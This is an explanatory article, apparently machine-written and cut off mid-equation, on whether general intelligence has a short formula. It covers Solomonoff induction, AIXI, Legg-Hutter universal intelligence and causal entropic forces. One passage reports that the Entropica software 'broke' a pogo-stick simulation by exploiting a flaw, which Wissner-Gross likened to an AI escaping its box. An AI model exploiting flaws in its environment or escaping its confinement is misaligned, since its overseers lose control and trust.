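# Is there a short formula for general intelligence? The search for one and the No-Free-Lunch theorems

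## What a short formula for intelligence would have to do

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of subjects, including subjects new to the learner. AI researchers have disagreed for decades about whether anyone could write its principle down in a few lines. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, says in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Marcus Hutter* that a single equation can describe it. Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at MIT, held that no such law exists. People often bring up the No-Free-Lunch theorems in this debate. According to these theorems, all learning or search methods perform equally when averaged over all possible problems in a given set, and some people think this rules out such a formula.

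### The comparison with Maxwell's equations

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, once guessed that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the engineering project coming last. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, take McCarthy to mean that intelligence has a compact theory, comparable to special relativity, which engineers could apply once somebody found it. Of the names on McCarthy's list, Maxwell's makes the best comparison, because his equations are so short and cover so much. Electricity, magnetism, light and radio all come under four lines:

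| Equation | In words |
|---|---|
| ∇·E = ρ/ε₀ | Electric field flows out of electric charge |
| ∇·B = 0 | Magnetic field lines have no beginning and no end |
| ∇×E = −∂B/∂t | A changing magnetic field makes an electric field circulate around it |
| ∇×B = μ₀J + μ₀ε₀ ∂E/∂t | Currents and changing electric fields make a magnetic field circulate around them |

E and B are the electric and magnetic fields, ρ is the charge density, J is the current density, and ε₀ and μ₀ are constants of nature.

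It took work to make Maxwell's equations short. The Feynman Lectures on Physics explain that a formula for the force between two moving charges is complicated, because of delays and the effects of acceleration. The laws become simple only when physicists describe a field at every point of space and relate its value at one point to its values at nearby points. Maxwell's 1865 version had twenty equations, and about two decades later Oliver Heaviside used vector notation to regroup them into four.

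Solving Maxwell's equations for a real object can take a great deal of computation, as well as information that the equations don't contain. Berkeley Lab's *Unprecedented Perlmutter Simulation Details Quantum Chip* (2025) describes how Zhi Jackie Yao, Andy Nonaka and their colleagues modelled a chip 10 millimetres square. They divided it into 11 billion cells and calculated the fields over more than a million time steps, which took seven hours on nearly 7,000 graphics processors. They also had to supply the layout, the wiring, the materials and the shape of the resonators. Without such details, which mathematicians call boundary and initial conditions, the equations have endless solutions. Berkeley Lab's *Electromagnetic & Quantum* adds that Maxwell's equations alone cannot model the superconducting qubits in devices of this kind.

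For intelligence, a rule for learning or a definition of ideal behaviour would play the role of Maxwell's four equations. The chip's layout and materials correspond to what the rule receives from outside, such as data, a body, an environment and a goal. The hours on the supercomputer correspond to training and deliberation, and the solved fields correspond to a finished mind and its knowledge. On this analogy, a formula for intelligence need not contain French grammar, just as Maxwell's equations don't contain the wiring of a chip.

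Engineers can usually get closer to the exact solution of Maxwell's equations by dividing space and time more finely and doing more computation, but nobody has a similar general guarantee for intelligence. The computation might take longer than any machine could run, or it might be impossible for any program to finish. Nearly all of the ability might also come from material outside the formula, in which case the short formula would explain very little.

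Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, compare present-day AI to the study of electricity between Volta in 1800 and Maxwell in 1864, because engineers can build useful systems but do not yet have a theory of them. They propose two principles, that functions worth learning break down into small reusable parts and that such functions give simple learning methods a reliable signal to follow. They consider the second more conjectural. Both principles describe the problems a learner faces more than the learner itself, so even if they are right, they would be only part of what McCarthy hoped for.

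### Goal, procedure and finished mind

People who argue over a "short formula" for intelligence often mean different things by it. The formula could state a goal, give a procedure for learning, or describe the finished mind.

Perfect chess has a short definition. A position is won for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position. It is lost if the player is in checkmate or can only move to positions that are won for the opponent. Any other position is a draw. Together with the rules of the game, this defines perfect chess, but no machine can use it from the opening position because there are far too many continuations. AIXI, Hutter's formula for an agent that plans by weighing every computable model of its world, is a definition of this kind for intelligence in general.

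A learning procedure is something a machine can run. Gradient descent, the main training method in modern AI, fits on one line: w ← w − η∇L(w). The list of adjustable numbers in a network is w, L measures the network's error on the data, and η sets the size of the step. The machine repeatedly adjusts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The formula leaves out the design of the network and contains none of what the network will learn.

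The finished mind is what exists after learning. An adult human brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections between its neurons, and a list of them all would be far too long to count as a short formula. A person who points to gradient descent and a person who points to the brain's wiring can therefore both be right about length, because one is describing a method of learning and the other a finished mind.

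### Nielsen's bet and Minsky's diversity

In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2015), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues from the history of science that apparent complexity is a poor reason to rule out a simple explanation. Few people in the sixteenth century could reasonably have expected one set of principles to explain the motions of stars, planets and comets, but Newton found one that also explained the tides. Quantum mechanics explains the periodic table with a few simple rules, and natural selection accounts for the diversity of living things. Nielsen grants that intelligence may still need many separate mechanisms. He finds the evidence from the brain inconclusive, though the genome holds far less information than the brain's wiring, and ferrets gained some rudimentary sight through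 rewired hearing areas.

The historical examples are a biased sample because they are all successes. Minsky recalled in an interview a failure from psychology, where a psychologist named Hull, who was good at finding laws of memory, had something like 120 of them by the time he gave up. Natural selection is also a poor example for anyone who wants a short description of a mind. It is a short account of how organisms come about, but no biologist could derive a giraffe from it. At most, it supports the idea that a short procedure can produce things that take a long description.

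Nielsen favors a simple algorithm, mainly because an optimist tries new things and so tends to discover more than a pessimist who may be "more correct" in a narrow sense. This is advice about how to do research, and it doesn't make the algorithm more likely to exist. Although Nielsen recommends acting as though one exists, he does not believe that anyone will ever find a really short program, "anywhere up to a thousand lines of code", that implements artificial intelligence, or an easily described neural network that does.

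Who wins the bet depends on what counts as the program. Suppose a thousand lines of code became an intelligent system after reading a large library. Nielsen would lose if only the code counted, but not if the library or the numbers the system had learned counted too. He doesn't say what he would count, but he leans towards counting only the code when he discusses the brain, since he measures the genome and treats a healthy upbringing as a side condition.

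Minsky's position is the best-known alternative. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described a mind as a crowd of small processes called agents, each mindless by itself. "The trick is that there is no trick," he wrote in *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section near the end of the book. He argued that people are intelligent because they have many imperfect methods and can switch to another when one fails. *Examining the Society of Mind*, by Minsky's student Push Singh, traces the idea to a robot that Minsky and Seymour Papert built to stack blocks. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone and also needed knowledge of which objects were likely to be there. No single method worked well by itself, even though a small child finds the task easy.

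Minsky (2006) later credited Newton, Maxwell, Einstein and Schrödinger with explaining most physical things by a few simple laws. In the same book, *The Emotion Machine*, he argued that psychology has no such set of laws, because the brain has hundreds of parts that evolved for particular jobs and tens of thousands of genes guide their construction. In a 2011 interview for Web of Stories, he said one should expect 7,000 principles of psychology, where a physicist might hope for seven.

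Nielsen replies that many different brain regions could still share underlying principles, just as planets and comets move differently under one law of gravity. That seems logically right. Minsky's anatomical evidence is about the finished mind, and a short procedure could in principle grow a mind with hundreds of specialised parts. Minsky's point about genes is harder to answer this way, since genes are part of the procedure. Neither point rules out a short statement of the goal. Minsky could have accepted the two-line definition of perfect chess and still reasonably said that it doesn't help anyone build a player.

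Salamon and colleagues frame the question in a way that addresses this complaint. They ask how far *efficient* algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, rather than being a collection of special-case solutions. Efficiency matters because, they note, a learner that does as well in the long run as any computable rival fits in 100 lines of Python if it has infinite computing power, which leaves open whether anything as general could run on real hardware.

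Salamon and colleagues look for evidence in how easily intelligence grows. Brain size correlates with intelligence, both within humans and across species, and complex learning evolved separately in primates, crows, parrots, elephants and the octopus's relatives. If intelligence were a list of unrelated tricks, adding more brain of the same kind should not help, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book will produce the numbers in the second half. On the other hand, people are very good at seeing and poor at long mental arithmetic, which looks more like a set of specialised tools. Salamon and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakly favours simple principles, but call this "extremely preliminary". They also observe that a general intelligence can only be useful if the many tasks it faces share some general regularity, so the answer depends partly on what the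 world is like.

### Learners, priors and the measurement of length

A *learner* is any method that takes in data and produces guesses about cases it has not seen. Suppose it receives three pairs of numbers, 1→1, 2→2 and 3→3, and has to guess what goes with 4. The rule "x" gives 4. The rule "x + (x−1)(x−2)(x−3)" also fits the three pairs exactly, but it gives 10. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one guess to another when the data fit both. Most people choose 4 because the rule is simpler. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that in modern machine learning, this preference for simplicity is itself a substantive assumption about which models are good, even though the word "simple" may sound neutral.

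A learner's *prior* expresses its bias as numerical weights on its hypotheses, set before it sees any data. For example, a learner might give a weight of 99% to the hypothesis that a coin is fair and 1% to the hypothesis that it is two-headed. After each toss, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability of the result under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The weight on the two-headed hypothesis rises to about 7.5% after three heads in a row and about 56% after seven. If that weight had started at zero, it would have stayed there however many heads came up.

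Something is *computable* if some program that always finishes can work it out. The billionth digit of π is computable, though the calculation is long. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the question of whether an arbitrary program will ever stop is not computable, because no single program can answer it correctly in every case.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Hutter likens it to the smallest possible self-extracting archive of a file. A million zeros have a tiny K, because "print 0 a million times" is a complete program. A million coin flips almost certainly have a K close to a million, because there are too few short programs to produce most sequences. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million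 can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

K does not depend on how long a program takes to run. A complete table of perfect chess moves would fill more storage than anyone could build, yet its K is small, because a short program could print it by searching the whole game. Likewise, the K of a trained network is at most about the combined length of its training code, its data and the random choices made during training, because anyone with these could repeat the run. A part can also be more complex than the whole. In Hutter's example, a short program prints a library of all possible 500-page books, but picking out one particular book takes a great deal of information. So the fact that brains obey short laws of physics does not show that a brain has a short description.

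All these lengths depend on a *reference machine*, the universal computer or programming language used to measure them. Somebody could design a language in which the single symbol "q" prints one particular run of a million coin flips, making that run extremely simple in that language. But a program in one language will run in another with an interpreter in front of it, so changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the object. This difference hardly matters for long objects, but it may matter very much for a formula of a few lines.

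Scoring a *predictor*, a rule that gives probabilities for the next symbol in a sequence, requires another measure, called *log loss*. For each symbol, the loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred, and these losses are summed over the sequence. A probability of 1/2 adds one bit and 1/4 adds two, while certainty adds nothing if it was right and an infinite loss if it was wrong. On a million zeros, a predictor that always gives even odds loses a million bits. A predictor that learns might, after n zeros, give the next zero a probability of (n+1)/(n+2). The product of its million probabilities is 1/1,000,001, so it loses only about 20 bits. A predictor that was certain of zeros from the start loses none. The learner's additional loss of about 20 bits is its *regret* relative to that predictor, and it arises because the learner had to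 find out from the sequence that zeros were likely.

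## Solomonoff induction and AIXI, the most complete formula proposed

AIXI, Hutter's formula for an ideal agent, combines a method of prediction with a method of choosing actions. The prediction method is much older. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964, and Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made it rigorous around 1970. The prediction method depends on a simple property of weighted averages.

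### A mixture of predictors

Suppose a forecaster has a list of predictors, ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, and does not know which of them to trust. She gives each one a positive weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to at most one. Let νᵢ(x) be the probability that predictor i gives to a whole sequence x, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to the symbols one after another. The mixture, ξ, gives the sequence the weighted sum:

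ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

To predict a symbol, she takes the weighted average of the predictors' probabilities. After each symbol she updates the weights, as did the learner deciding whether a coin was fair or two-headed, who was using a mixture of two predictors.

The mixture's regret against predictor i is at most log(1/wᵢ), on every sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a proof that takes two lines:

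1. ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x), because a sum of terms that are never negative is at least as large as any one of them.
2. Therefore log(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log(1/νᵢ(x)) + log(1/wᵢ).

The left side of the second line is the mixture's total log loss, and the first term on the right is predictor i's. The mixture's loss exceeds predictor i's by at most log(1/wᵢ).

For example, if the mixture gives the fair coin a weight of 0.99 and the two-headed coin a weight of 0.01, and ten heads come up, the fair-coin predictor loses 10 bits and the two-headed one loses none. The mixture loses about 6.5 bits, just under the limit of log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Another thousand heads would add almost nothing to its loss.

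The proof assumes nothing about where the sequence came from. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) even allows an adversary to choose it. The proof requires only that the weights be positive and have a limited sum. The forecaster's guarantee therefore holds for every predictor on her list, but the list may not contain any good predictors.

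### Every program on the list

Solomonoff put every program on the list. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The programs have to be self-delimiting, meaning that no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. Without this rule the weights would add up to infinity, because the 2ⁿ strings of n bits would each get a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, adding 1 to the total for every length n. With the rule, 2^(−ℓ) is the chance of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit.

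Prediction with this mixture is called Solomonoff induction. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter describes it as a combination of two old principles. One is Occam's razor, which is to prefer simple explanations. The other, which he credits to Epicurus, is to keep every explanation that still fits the data.

Suppose the data so far are a hundred ones. A program that prints ones forever fits them, and so does a program that prints a hundred ones and then switches to zeros. The second has to contain the number 100. If this makes it ten bits longer, it starts with 1/1,024 of the first program's weight. Both have predicted every bit correctly, so the ratio has not changed, and the mixture still strongly favours a one as the next bit. If a zero comes next, the first program's weight falls to zero and the second gains weight.

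Now take a rule that a 20-bit program can state. Its weight is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and log₂(1/wᵢ) is 20. If the rule predicts a million symbols perfectly, it loses nothing and the mixture loses at most about 20 bits over the whole million. The limit is still about 20 bits after a trillion symbols. The mixture also loses at least one bit whenever it gives the symbol that occurs a probability of one half or less, so this can happen only about 20 times, ever. (The "about" covers the few bits it may take to turn a statement of the rule into a working predictor.)

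The same holds for rules that only give probabilities. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time loses about 0.97 bits per toss because the tosses are random, but the mixture's total additional loss is at most the length in bits of the program that describes the coin. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) also gives a bound on the number of wrong guesses. Someone who knows the coin's bias would always guess heads and be wrong about 400,000 times in a million tosses. If a 20-bit program describes the coin, the mixture would make at most about 4,700 more mistakes on average.

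Twenty bits is a very short program, though. A rule that needs ten million bits gets a guarantee of ten million bits, which is worthless on a sequence of one million symbols. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that these "constants" become large when the competitor is a specialised method that uses background information. The constants also depend on the reference machine. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the rule is short and the sequence is long, and much weaker when the rule is complicated and there is little data.

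### From prediction to action

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 to extend Solomonoff induction from predictors to agents. He observed that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but would not by itself produce a machine that could drive a car or survive in nature. Nobody had defined those problems exactly, and he proposed AIXI as a way to define them.

An agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a number, the reward. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible. With actions written as a, AIXI's choice in cycle k is:

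aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{xₖ} max{aₖ₊₁} Σ{xₖ₊₁} … max{aₘ} Σ{xₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| aₖ | The action in the present cycle, k |
| xₖ | What the agent receives in cycle k: an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ |
| m | The last cycle the agent plans for, known as its horizon |
| rₖ + … + rₘ | The total reward from now until the horizon |
| q | A program that takes actions as input and outputs observations and rewards |
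| Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q)) | The combined weight of all programs that would output exactly x₁…xₘ if the agent took the actions a₁…aₘ |
| Σ{xₖ} | A sum over everything the environment might send back |
| max{aₖ₊₁} | The value of the best available action in the next cycle |
| arg max{aₖ} | The present action that gives the highest total |

The last sum is Solomonoff's mixture, with the programs now serving as candidate environments. Programs inconsistent with what the agent has already seen contribute nothing. The alternating maxima and sums are ordinary planning, in which the agent picks the action with the best average result over the possible responses, assuming it will choose the same way after each response until the horizon.

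For example, suppose only two programs fit the history, one 3 bits long and one 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. The agent can pull one of two levers each cycle. The left lever gives a reward of 1 under both programs, while the right lever gives 0 under the 3-bit program and 3 under the 5-bit program. With one cycle remaining, the left lever is worth 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32 and the right lever 3/32, so AIXI pulls left. With three cycles remaining, pulling left every time is worth 15/32. But if the agent pulled right first, it would learn which program is true and could pull the better lever in the other two cycles. That plan is worth 2/8 + 9/32 = 17/32, so AIXI pulls right first.

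AIXI explores without a separate rule telling it to. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that it explores when the information is likely to bring in more reward later, and stops when it is sufficiently certain. The paper also states that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent can still do better in a particular environment.

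*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a game. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. "Yes" wins the note in each of the first twelve rounds, but anyone who says "Yes" in the thirteenth is shot. A less intelligent player who has not noticed the pattern may say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still call "Yes" the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

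AIXI's guarantees are weaker than those of Solomonoff induction because actions can do permanent damage. Hutter imagines two worlds in which the first action decides everything. In one world, action 0 leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, and action 1 leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. In the other world, the results are swapped. Both worlds have very short descriptions, but no agent can do well in both. A predictor that guesses wrong sees the right answer and carries on, whereas this agent can't recover from a wrong first action. So no bound that depends only on the complexity of the environment, like the 20 bits, can hold for agents in general.

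Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. This is a weak guarantee, and many poor agents might share it. In 2011, Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed that for any agent that never acts at random, including AIXI, there are environments where it can keep falling short of the best possible score by almost a quarter of the scale, however long it learns (cited in Kim and Lee, 2026, *A Model-Free Universal AI*). A bad choice of reference machine can even give AIXI what *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls a "dogmatic prior", a strong expectation that it will get zero reward forever if it ever departs from some arbitrary policy.

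### A score for every agent

Legg and Hutter turned the same mathematics into a scale for measuring any agent. They start from a sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they had surveyed some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is:

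Υ(π) = Σ{μ} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ runs over all computable environments, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in it. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps V finite and lets them avoid choosing how much to discount future rewards. A computable environment can still be random, as a fair coin is, if a program can compute its probabilities.

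They then rank some simple agents by reasoning about the formula. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses even the simplest regularities. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores low because it can only play chess. An agent that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than both, although it would lose to Deep Blue at chess. It still fails in an environment that rewards alternating between "up" and "down", because it does not remember its own last action. A version with a longer memory succeeds there but fails on a playground slide, where climbing earns no reward and sliding down earns a high reward in the next cycle. It fails until it learns to look two steps ahead.

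The ranking seems sensible, but the weights shrink extremely fast as environments take more bits to program. If chess and an opponent took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the score, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. Two agents that both mastered every simple environment would have almost the same score, even if only one of them could also do physics. The formula would still rank them, but the differences people care about most would barely affect their scores.

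AIXI has the highest possible score, but this follows from how AIXI and the measure are defined. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier paper, Legg and Hutter show that the weighted sum equals the agent's expected reward in the mixture of all environments, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises this reward. They also say that they derived the measure from an ordering Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that it captures intelligence.

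### Why no program can compute any of this

A computer can approximate ξ(x) by running all programs, giving each a share of the time, and adding up the weights of those that reproduce the data. The total never falls, and it approaches the true value. But a program that has printed nothing for a while may be about to print the right symbol, or it may run forever without printing anything more. Turing's result on the halting problem rules out any general way of telling which, so nobody can know how much weight is still missing.

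Predictions are harder to approximate, because the probability of the next symbol is one of these totals divided by another, and as both rise, the ratio can move in either direction. Sterkenburg points out that the estimates converge on the right answer, but a later estimate may be less accurate than an earlier one. A forecaster has to stop at some point and announce a number, and if she stops according to a computable rule, her predictions are no longer universal. A cleverer design would not avoid this, because the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed with a diagonal argument that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern.

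Another problem with the universal intelligence measure is that no program can compute K. If one could, a slightly larger program, perhaps ten thousand bits long, could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a K above a million. But since that program prints the string, the string's K would be at most about ten thousand, which is a contradiction.

AIXI has all these difficulties, and its planning requires further computation. With four actions, ten possible responses and twenty cycles to look ahead, even an agent that already knows the right probabilities has about 10³² possible futures to consider.

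Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI's incomputability also prevents it from considering itself, or another AIXI, as part of its environment, because its candidate environments are all computable. They credit Meulemans and colleagues with a recent extension of the theory in which the environments may contain other universal agents.

### Bounded versions, from AIXItl to 2026

Hutter proposed a computable version, AIXItl, in which ℓ limits the length of the programs and t limits their running time. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate, runs them all in every cycle, and takes the action with the highest estimate. By Hutter's ordering, it is at least as intelligent as any other agent within the same limits. Its computation time is about t · 2^ℓ. With a limit of 300 bits, roughly 37 typed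 characters, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible programs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no one could run AIXItl on an interesting problem.

Joel Veness, Hutter and others built a version that does run, MC-AIXI-CTW, and published it in 2011. It replaces both expensive parts of the formula:

- For prediction it uses context tree weighting, which guesses the next bit from the most recent bits and mixes all the ways of deciding how many of them matter. This is still a mixture, so the regret bound still holds, but only against predictors of this limited type. Each update takes time proportional to the longest memory allowed.
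- For planning it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of going through all of them.

In a 2013 article in The Conversation, Hutter reported that such an approximation could learn Pac-Man, TicTacToe and Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game with three cards, without being told the rules. The games themselves are not hard, but he thought it remarkable that one agent could learn them all. He described the work as "at a toy stage".

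The test problems in 2026 are about the same size. Kim and Lee introduce an agent called AIQI, which uses a universal mixture to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring, without modelling its environment. It picks the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random moves. They prove that, under certain conditions, it comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour in the long run. They then compare a computable version, AIQI-CTW, with MC-AIXI-CTW on three tasks: Kuhn poker, finding a goal on a 4×4 grid, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it. AIQI-CTW earned more reward for the same computing time on all three, mainly because it does not have to search through possible futures. MC-AIXI-CTW can also play these games optimally if it gets orders of magnitude more computation.

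Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, call the approximations "still impractical", including versions with a "speed prior", which penalises programs for running time as well as length. They accept that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. But companies train large language models by minimising log loss on enormous amounts of text, and they say this could in principle approach Solomonoff's ideal as models grow. In their view, adding planning would then give something like AIXI. Ebtekar and colleagues likewise cite preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, some of it from neural networks that researchers trained to imitate it.

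This may turn out to be right, though Genewein and colleagues say their arguments are "neither complete nor conclusive". If it is, the formula would be useful for explaining large language models, but engineers did not use it to develop them.

### Goal, procedure and mind in AIXI

As a statement of a goal, AIXI fits on one line and applies to any computable environment, whereas the definition of perfect chess covers only chess. Someone still has to choose the horizon and the reference machine, and the reward comes from outside the formula. An engineer who wanted a robot to be a good nurse, for example, would still have to define good nursing.

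Solomonoff induction fails as a procedure. Someone who runs more programs for longer does approach Solomonoff's predictions, but can't tell how close they are, as an engineer can when refining the grid for Maxwell's equations. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory with thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for a modern combustion engine. The comparison may be generous to Solomonoff induction, since thermodynamics at least gives engineers limits they can calculate.

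A full description of AIXI after it had run for a long time would not be short either, because it would include both the one-line formula and the complete record of actions, observations and rewards. AIXI never condenses that record into a smaller set of lessons. In every cycle, it goes back to the whole record and weighs all the programs again.

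## Equations for intelligence drawn from physics and neuroscience

AIXI needs somebody to supply its reward. In 2013 the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer published an equation for intelligent behaviour that has no reward. A system that follows it acts to keep many futures possible. The neuroscientist Karl Friston had already proposed that living things act to keep surprise low. Poggio and Gabrieli look for laws in the problems a learner faces.

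### Causal entropic forces

Entropy measures, roughly, how many arrangements a system could be in. A stretched rubber band pulls back mostly because its long molecules have far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, and physicists call this kind of pull an entropic force. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, replaced present arrangements with the paths a system might take into the future:

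F(X₀, τ) = T ∇S(X, τ), evaluated at X = X₀

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | The force on the system |
| X₀ | The system's present state |
| τ | The horizon, or how far into the future the paths run |
| S(X, τ) | The entropy of the paths that start from state X: −k Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each path and k is Boltzmann's constant |
| ∇ | The gradient, which gives the direction in which S rises fastest and how steeply it rises |
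| T | The "causal path temperature", a number that sets the strength of the force |

Suppose a counter in a corridor five squares long moves one square left or right at random, except at the ends, where it has only one possible move. From the middle square, it can take four equally likely two-move paths, so the entropy of its paths is 2 bits. The entropy is 1.5 bits from either square next to the middle and 1 bit from either end. The force therefore pushes the counter towards the middle, where the entropy is highest. In the researchers' simulation, a particle in a box also moved to the centre.

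They next simulated a cart with a pole hanging from it. They applied the force only to the cart, and the cart's motion swung the pole up and kept it upright. An upright pole can easily fall to any other angle, so more futures are open to it than to a hanging one. This worked only when the force was strong enough to lift the pole and the horizon was longer than the pole took to swing through half a circle.

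The tool-use puzzle had three discs. The force acted on a large disc, and a small disc was trapped in a tube too narrow for the large one to enter. The large disc knocked a second small disc into the tube, which freed the trapped one. In another puzzle, two discs in separate compartments pushed down together on the two ends of a string and pulled a third disc within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer modelled these puzzles on tests for chimpanzees, crows and elephants.

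Wissner-Gross shortened the equation to F = T∇S_τ for a TEDx talk, *A new equation for intelligence* (2013). According to Amara's transcript, he said it was probably the closest thing to an "E = mc²" for intelligence he had seen.

### Objections to the entropic force

To calculate the force, the software needs a model of how carts, poles and discs will move. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) reports that the researchers gave their software, Entropica, a model of each situation. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real agent could use "learned models of their world", but their equation, unlike AIXI's, does not include a way to learn one. Wissner-Gross also told io9, in *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, about an earlier test with a pogo stick, in which Entropica "broke" the simulation by pushing up and down in a particular pattern.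 He compared this to an AI trying to escape from its box. It also suggests that the software was only as good as its model, because the pattern exploited a flaw in the simulation that real physics does not have.

Keeping options open is not always wise either. Wissner-Gross answers that a drive for future freedom can still produce goals, as when a person goes through a narrow tunnel to reach open country or ties up money in an investment to have more of it later. That explains sacrifices that lead to more freedom later, but not goals that end the game. Checkmate leaves no further moves, so a chess player who only wanted to keep the game's future open would avoid it. Wissner-Gross told io9 that good Go programs choose the move that preserves the greatest fraction of possible *wins*. To count wins, a program needs a definition of winning, which is a goal supplied from outside.

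Hilbert Kappen, who works on neurophysics at Radboud University, raised a more damaging problem in *Comment: Causal entropic forces* (2013), arguing that the force should be zero in the simplest simulations. In the corridor example, the counter had fewer paths near the ends because one of its moves was missing there. If a push into the wall instead counts as a move that leaves the counter in place, every square has two moves and four equally likely two-move paths. The entropy is then 2 bits everywhere, so there is no gradient to produce a force.

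Kappen's proof applies the same reasoning to any system that receives random kicks of the same size wherever it is. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, and with bell-curve noise the entropy of a step depends only on how widely the kicks spread, which is the same everywhere. Elastic bounces off a wall don't change the entropy, because a path that bounces is a mirror image of one that carried straight on. If time is continuous, the entropy becomes infinite. It could be measured relative to some reference motion, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one. Kappen says the argument might not apply to the tool and string puzzles if part of the system was hidden, but he makes no such exception for the particle in the box or the pole.

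Wissner-Gross and Freer seem not to have replied to Kappen in print. If he is right, their published formula does not explain why their simulated cart balanced its pole. Researchers still use the idea. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025), for example, describes agents that estimate the path entropy around them and follow its gradient.

The best-known critics were the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote the New Yorker article *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything* (2013). The science writer Philip Ball reports in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013) that they complained the physics was "made up", since real particles do not look ahead. Ball defended the paper on this point because physicists often explore imaginary laws to see what would follow. He was less impressed by the promotional video and asked whether Entropica had really made money trading stocks.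 The narration in the TEDx talk describes a simulated stock that trades within a range, for which buying low and selling high is a safe strategy.

Davis thought the disagreement came partly from their different fields. He told Ball that physicists might admire a short equation that produces something like elementary intelligence, but as AI researchers and psychologists "we care very little about parsimony", because useful theories of the mind and useful AI programs are seldom very parsimonious. This view, which is close to Minsky's, is a reason to doubt that a short equation will be useful, but it doesn't show that none exists.

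Others studied the idea of keeping options open both before and after *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). A researcher commenting in LessWrong's thread on the paper pointed out that Daniel Polani had studied an almost identical quantity, "empowerment", for years. More recently, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues proposed in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022) that agents aim to occupy as much as possible of the space of future actions and states, and that food and other rewards are only means to keep moving. Their simulated agents danced, played hide-and-seek and showed a basic form of altruism. Such a drive leads agents to seek food only if the modeller builds a world where movement takes energy and food provides it.

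### The free energy principle

Friston starts from the fact that a living thing has to stay within a narrow range of conditions. A fish on dry land is in a state that fish rarely occupy, and it will soon die. If a creature has a model of what it normally senses, the *surprise* of an observation o is −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the model gives it. This is the model's log loss on that observation.

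Surprise is often too hard to calculate. To find p(o), a creature would have to consider everything that might have caused the observation, and in a rich world the list is enormous. Friston's proposal, which borrows a method from statistics and machine learning, is that the brain works with a different quantity, called the *variational free energy*:

F = Σ{s} q(s) log [q(s) / p(o, s)] = −log p(o) + D

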